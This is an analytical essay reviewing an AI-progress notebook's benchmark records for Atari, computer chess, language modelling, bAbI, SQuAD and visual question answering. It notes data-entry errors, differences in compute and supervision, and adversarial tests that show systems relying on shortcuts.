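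Test games varied in length too. In the racing game Enduro, DQN's score falls from 661 in 2013 to 302 in February 2015, then rises to 729 that September. In the February experiment, DeepMind stopped test games after five minutes and noted that Enduro scores were higher without that limit. The 661 was also the score from the best single game, so the drop probably has nothing to do with the agent's ability.

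**Units.** Some of the 2012 SARSA scores are implausibly low. The notebook gives 16.2 for Battle Zone, while another method from the same month scored 15,820. Other games show the same pattern:

| Game | SARSA entry | Possible true score | Other 2012 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle Zone | 16.2 | 16,200 | 15,820 |
| Chopper Command | 16.9 | 1,690 | 1,582 |
| Star Gunner | 9.4 | 940 | 1,070 |
| Atlantis | 852.9 | 85,290 | 62,687 |

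The third column multiplies the Battle Zone entry by 1,000 and the others by 100. The results are close enough to the other method's scores to suggest that somebody recorded these games in hundreds or thousands of points. Bellemare, Veness and Bowling's paper has no game-by-game table of scores to check this against. Eckersley and Nasser may have copied the figures from DeepMind's 2015 comparison, which listed SARSA's results for each game.

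Such an error would hardly affect the record scores, but it would badly distort an estimate of growth. The notebook's best Battle Zone score is about 2,300 times SARSA's entry but only slightly more than double the other 2012 score.

### Atari after August 2017

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) proposed stricter test rules a month after the newest entry in the saved 2017 copy. In its best-known change, the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of using the new one. This adds randomness throughout the game, whereas the "noop" method adds it only at the start. The paper also recommended reporting scores after fixed amounts of training.

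Atari scores kept rising quickly. Early in 2017, Brundage extended the trend by eye and forecast that the best median human-normalised score would be between 300% and 500% by the end of the year. The record was then about 150% for agents that used the same settings in every game. The forecast came true when an agent called Ape-X reached 434%.

But Ape-X used far more computing power and practice than earlier agents. The best median Brundage could find for an agent using resources comparable to those of 2016 was 223%, from an agent called Rainbow. By that comparison, 73 of the 284 points gained, or about a quarter, came without a large increase in resources. Marc Bellemare, who helped create the Atari test software, told Brundage that the forecast would have failed "comparing compute-for-compute". He thought results like Ape-X's partly reflected the resources available to researchers.

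In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first agent to beat the human baseline in all 57 games, according to CodeSOTA's *Atari Games*. Those games include all eleven on the notebook's unsolved list. The page describes learning speed as the newer frontier and gives the later agents BBF and MEME as examples.

*Standardized Atari Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning (Saber)* attempts to set common rules, because scores had been hard to compare with each other or with human performance. Fan (2021) argues that the usual criterion for "superhuman" play underestimates what people can do, and proposes using human world records instead.

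In Breakout, for example, A3C's 767 points are 2,542% on the scale set by DeepMind's tester, but only 89% if the formula uses the 864-point maximum, which expert players have reached, instead of the tester's score. The objection weakens the notebook's claim that agents played most of the games "better than humans", since the human they beat was one tester with two hours' practice, but agents still made progress between 2012 and 2017.

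### Chess ratings

The notebook's chess table starts in 1984 with a rating of 1631 for the Novag Super Constellation, a dedicated chess computer, and ends in February 2017 with 3393 for the program Stockfish. That is an average gain of about 55 points a year. Chess ratings have no fixed maximum, and a difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

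Here $d$ is the stronger player's lead in rating points and $E$ is its expected share of a match's points, counting a draw as half. A lead of 55, a typical year's progress, gives 58%, which was enough to narrowly win a match against the previous year's best program.

The highest rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose by 303 points in 2008, to 3238, but was only 3241 at the end of 2013. Hardware explains part of this slowdown. In 2008 the machine listed beside the top program changed from a 1.2 GHz Athlon to a much faster four-core processor. The machine then stayed the same until the end of 2016, so any further gains had to come from better software.

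The top rating rose by about 38 points a year from 2001 to 2007 and by 16 a year from 2008 to 2016. Hardware was unchanged within each period, so these rates show roughly how much better software contributed. Both are well below the overall average of 55 points a year, which suggests that faster computers also contributed a good deal.

The table also combines several rating lists. Rybka 1.1 is rated 2995 on one list in May 2006, while the newer Rybka 1.2 is rated 2902 on the Swedish list that December. The difference probably reflects the lists and the computers used, not a worse program. The notebook's source for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a page on the question-and-answer site Quora. The Swedish ratings alone rise 54 points a year from 1984 to 2016, so these problems don't change the long-run trend much.

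Eckersley and Nasser listed computer chess as solved and considered abstract strategy games largely solved at a superhuman level. They left open whether a program could learn the rules of such games from examples or written instructions. The notebook has separate metrics for learning chess and Go this way, with no verdict on either.

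## Language modelling, reading comprehension and questions about images

A program would have to understand written instructions before it could learn chess from them. The notebook's language tests measure how well programs predict text and answer questions about it. A related group of tests measures how well they answer questions about pictures.

### Perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next in a text. Researchers judge it by the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, and the usual score is perplexity:

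$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

$N$ is the number of words and $p$ is the probability the model gave to word $w_i$, given the words before it. Suppose a model gives four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, but no model can reach 1 on real text because writers aren't fully predictable.

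Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* notes that the score also depends on how a program splits text into words or parts of words. Two perplexities are therefore comparable only if they were measured on the same text, split the same way.

### Old networks and new designs on the Penn Treebank

The Penn Treebank is a million words of *Wall Street Journal* text from 1989. In the usual version, as described by Hugging Face, placeholders replace numbers and rare words. The saved 2017 copy plots the results without a table, so the values below come from the original papers, as compiled in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017). They may not match every point on the graph.

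| Year | System | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | LSTM | 24 million | 78.4 |
| 2016 | LSTM with newer training methods | 28 million | 69.0 |
| 2016 | Recurrent highway network | 24 million | 65.4 |
| 2016 | Network found by automated search | 54 million | 62.4 |
| 2017 | LSTM, retuned by Melis and colleagues | 24 million | 58.3 |
| 2017 | AWD-LSTM | 24 million | 57.3 |

The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a 1997 design that reads a text in order and keeps a running memory of it. In the table, newer designs seem to overtake it up to 2016. Melis and colleagues doubted this, because each research group had tuned its own system with different code and different amounts of computing power. They gave three designs the same number of parameters and used an automatic tuner to choose settings such as the learning rate. With 24 million parameters, the LSTM did best, scoring 58.3,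 compared with 59.7 for the network found by automated search and 62.2 for the recurrent highway network. Even an LSTM with 10 million parameters scored 59.6, which beat the published result of a searched network more than five times its size.

New designs explain much less of the fall in perplexity than the sequence of records suggests. Tuning explains some of it, but so do training methods from the intervening years, which the retuned LSTM also used. Without one of these methods, which uses the same word representations for input and output, the LSTM's perplexity rose from 58.3 to 63.2. Melis and colleagues thought the highway network gained less from retuning because its inventors had already tuned it extensively. The records therefore partly reflect how much effort each group put into its own system.

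They also estimated that a gap of about 1.0 was a reliable difference. That is exactly the gap between their LSTM and AWD-LSTM, the system in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017), so the last step in the table is marginal.

The size of the improvement also depends on whether it is measured in perplexity or in bits per word. From 2014 to 2017 perplexity fell by 26%, from 78.4 to 58.3. As The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* explains, the base-2 logarithm of perplexity is the average number of bits needed to encode each word with the model's predictions. In bits per word, the same improvement is only 7%, from 6.29 to 5.87.

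### Predicting Wikipedia one character at a time

The notebook's Hutter Prize metric uses 100 million characters of Wikipedia and measures bits per character. The best score fell from 1.6 in June 2011 to 1.313 in October 2016. Perplexity, the equivalent number of equally likely options for each character, fell from about 3.0 to about 2.5.

Eckersley and Nasser compared these scores with a human estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits, which the mathematician Claude Shannon obtained in 1951 by having people guess the next letter of a text. The best program seems to be just outside the human range, but the comparison is loose because Shannon's text had only letters and spaces, while the Wikipedia file has 205 different symbols. Eckersley and Nasser also noted that later human estimates varied with the text, and some were well above 1.3 bits.

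The notebook was already missing a better result. Melis and colleagues list a score of 1.27 for a large recurrent highway network, but the notebook has only an earlier score of 1.32 for that design. If the target was 1.3, adding the missing result would explain why the metric's label changed from "not solved" to "SOLVED" by September 2017.

### bAbI and the 2015 record

Facebook's bAbI tests 20 kinds of simple reasoning, such as counting, deduction and finding a path, with questions about stories that a program generates. In one story, Sandra goes to the garden and takes the milk there, and the question is where the milk is. The version with 10,000 training examples per task was solved and the version with 1,000 was not, though both had the same target.

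With 1,000 examples, the best score in the notebook is 93.6%, from June 2015. The later entries are all lower because the 2015 system, DMN, had extra help in training. bAbI includes labels showing which sentences in a story matter for each question, and Kumar, Ondruska and colleagues (2015), in *Ask Me Anything*, used those labels to train DMN. They first trained it to pick out the right sentences, then added answering the questions. The best later system, QRN, learned from questions and answers alone (Seo, Min and colleagues, 2016, *Query-Reduction Networks for Question Answering*).

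This table rearranges the notebook's scores by the help each system had:

| System | Date | Relevant sentences marked? | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemNN | Feb 2015 | Yes | 93.3% | |
| DMN | Jun 2015 | Yes | 93.6% | |
| MemN2N | Mar 2015 | No | 86.1% | 93.4% |
| DMN+ | 2016 | No | 66.8% | 97.2% |
| EntNet | Dec 2016 | No | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| QRN | Dec 2016 | No | 90.1% | 99.7% |

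Among systems without the marks, the best score with 1,000 examples rose from 86.1% to 90.1% in 21 months. Eckersley and Nasser knew that the marks mattered, and labelled MemNN's entry "1k + strong supervision". But they put that entry in the table for 10,000 examples, and they gave DMN no such label.

Xiong, Merity and Socher (2016), in *Dynamic Memory Networks for Visual and Textual Question Answering*, acknowledged that nobody had shown whether DMN would do well if the supporting facts weren't marked during training. Their improved version, DMN+, did well without the marks when it had 10,000 examples, but scored very poorly with 1,000.

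EntNet's score of 89.1% is doubtful. *Question Dependent Recurrent Entity Network for Question Answering* (2017) reports an average error of 29.6% for the same design with 1,000 examples, or 70.4% correct. Its score for MemN2N is identical to the notebook's, so the two sources differ only on EntNet. QRN holds the record whichever EntNet score is correct.

An average over 20 tasks can also hide poor results on individual tasks. DMN scored above 95% on 18 tasks, but only 59.6% on questions about relative position and 34.5% on finding a path. Kumar and colleagues warned that success on bAbI's artificial stories was necessary but not sufficient to show the same ability on real text.

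### SQuAD and its two scores

Eckersley and Nasser wrote that the harder reading tests were "generally not solved, though progress is fairly promising". The best known was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), with more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Every answer is a series of consecutive words from the paragraph.

Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words by combining precision $P$, the share of the system's words that are in the reference, with recall $R$, the share of the reference's words that the system found:

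$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference is "John Elway" and the system answers "quarterback John Elway", precision ($P$) is 2/3, recall ($R$) is 1 and F1 is 0.8, but the exact match score is 0.

| | Best in Nov 2016 | Best in Aug 2017 | Human | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 71.6% | 77.7% | 82.3% | 57% |
| F1 | 80.4% | 84.9% | 91.2% | 42% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Eckersley and Nasser described the two scores as "closely correlated", and they do rank systems similarly, but one makes the systems look closer to human performance than the other does.

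The final scores probably contain a mistake. The notebook gives two different systems, DCN+ and RMR, the same scores of 77.678 and 84.888. Two systems are very unlikely to match to three decimal places on both measures, so somebody probably copied one system's scores into the other's row. The DCN+ paper, from later in 2017, reports 78.9% and 86.0%, which suggests that the error is in the DCN+ row, though the system may also have improved in the meantime.

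In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba reached exact-match scores of 82.65% and 82.44%, just above the human score of 82.30%. Both systems' F1 scores were still more than two points below the human score, though news reports announced that machines could now read better than people. The human exact-match score was also rather low, because it came from checking one person's answer against other people's, and people who understand a paragraph equally well often include or leave out different minor words.

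### Misleading sentences and unanswerable questions

A system can answer many SQuAD questions by finding a phrase of the right type near words from the question. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested how much systems relied on this by adding a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. A program altered key words in the question, made up a false answer of the right type and combined the two into a statement. Paid workers then corrected the grammar.

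According to one paragraph, John Elway played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The sentence added to it describes a quarterback named Jeff Dean who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". One system had correctly answered "John Elway" when asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, but it changed its answer to "Jeff Dean" after the sentence was added.

In their main test, Jia and Liang tried up to five such sentences on each system and kept the one that lowered its score the most. The average F1 of 16 systems fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. People's scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, mostly because choosing the worst of several attempts also picks up ordinary human mistakes. In a fairer comparison, which added one sentence chosen at random, people lost 3.4 points, while the systems' average, calculated from the published scores, fell by about 29 points to 46.6%.

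The progress on SQuAD only partly carried over to these altered paragraphs. The best system was 30.7 points ahead of the simplest on the original paragraphs and 19.4 points ahead with a random sentence added. Two systems differed by almost 11 points on the original paragraphs but by only 1.4 on the altered ones. Accuracy gains on ImageNet had carried over in full to new photographs, but the researchers who collected those photographs were trying to reproduce the original test, whereas Jia and Liang designed their changes to make systems fail.

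In 2018, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released SQuAD 2.0, which adds more than 50,000 questions that seem answerable from the accompanying paragraph but aren't. Systems also have to recognise when to give no answer. A strong system that scored 86% F1 on the original version scored 66% on the new one.

### The same score near a ceiling and below one

The notebook's other reading tests cover longer periods. The third column gives the range where the first paper in the table tested two systems.

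| Test | Period | First paper | Best | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN news | 2015–2016 | 63.0–63.8% | 77.9% | ? |
| Daily Mail news | 2015–2016 | 68.0–69.0% | 80.9% | ? |
| Children's Book Test, names | 2016 | 70.6–71.0% | 74.9% | Not solved |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 2016 | 67.5–68.9% | 71.9% | Not solved |
| MCTest, 160 stories | 2013–2016 | 69.2% | 75.3% | ? |
| MCTest, 500 stories | 2013–2016 | 63.3% | 71.0% | ? |

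In the CNN test, a system reads a news article and fills in a name missing from a one-sentence summary. A program built the questions automatically and replaced every name with a code, so that systems couldn't use information about famous people learned elsewhere. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (2016), Chen, Bolton and Manning checked 100 questions by hand and judged that 25 either contained errors made by the program or were too ambiguous or hard even for people. They concluded that systems were already close to the best achievable score.

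A system that answered all the sound questions and none of the others would score about 75%. The best score in the notebook, 77.9%, is slightly higher. Lucky guesses could explain the difference, and so could sampling error, since a check of 100 questions can easily be off by several points.

In the Children's Book Test, a system reads 20 sentences from a story and then picks a missing word from ten choices. Its creators measured human accuracy at about 82% for both names and common nouns. The best systems in the notebook were still about 7 points short on names and 10 on common nouns. A score of 75% was therefore near the limit on CNN but left clear room for improvement on the Children's Book Test, a difference readers can't see from the notebook's scores alone.

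### Answering without looking at the picture

Visual question answering (VQA) tests have a similar problem with shortcuts. In the main dataset, people wrote questions about photographs and simple drawn scenes. On the drawn scenes, a system given only the questions scored 57.2%, while the best system also given the pictures scored 70.4%. With multiple-choice answers, the scores were 61.4% and 74.4%.

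A system could answer many questions about photographs without looking at them, because the answers were predictable. In *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), Goyal and colleagues found that "tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". They built a second version of the test that pairs each question with two similar pictures that have different answers, so a system that ignores the pictures can't get both right.

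The method MCB has the notebook's highest score on the original version, 66.5%, but scored 62.3% on the second. Part of this drop may be unrelated to the new pictures, because the label "MCB 7 att." indicates that seven models together produced the higher score, while a single model seems to have produced the lower one. A simpler system in Eckersley and Nasser's table allows a cleaner comparison. Its developers reported 58.2% for their code on the first version, and the notebook lists it at 54.2% on the second, a drop of about four points.

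The best score on the second version rose from 62.3% in December 2016 to 70.3% in July 2017, higher than any score in the notebook for the easier first version. This was still below the score of about 83% that people achieved on the first version.

### The same tests in 2025 and 2026

Models soon passed the human scores on the question-answering tests. Google's BERT passed the human F1 score on the original SQuAD in October 2018, and Google's ALBERT passed both human scores on SQuAD 2.0 in September 2019. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) still had sections on SQuAD and VQA, alongside the newer language tests GLUE and SuperGLUE. By 2022, Google's PaLI had scored 84.3% on the second version of VQA, above a human baseline of about 81%.

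In 2025 and 2026, these tests are too easy to be useful for comparing leading models. Their questions and answers have also been online for years, so they may be in a model's training data.

Penn Treebank scores kept improving too, partly because researchers changed what a model was allowed to do. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) lowered the record to 51.1 a month after the saved 2017 copy's last entries, by letting the model keep learning from the test text as it read. The leaderboard *Language Modelling on Penn Treebank (Word Level)* gives validation scores, measured on a separate portion of the text that researchers use for tuning. AWD-LSTM scored 60.0 on that portion in 2017. *Mogrifier LSTM* (2019) reached 44.8 with dynamic evaluation, and a system also trained on other text reached 36.1 the same year. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 20.5 on the Penn Treebank in 2020 without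 specific training on it.

Old Penn Treebank results are still useful as historical data. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues combined them with scores on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, for a total of more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given score had halved about every eight months. Their 90% confidence interval runs from around 2 to 22 months, so the evidence for fast improvement is much stronger than the evidence for any exact rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) still cites the eight-month figure, alongside two newer estimates that imply halving times of six and seven and a half months.
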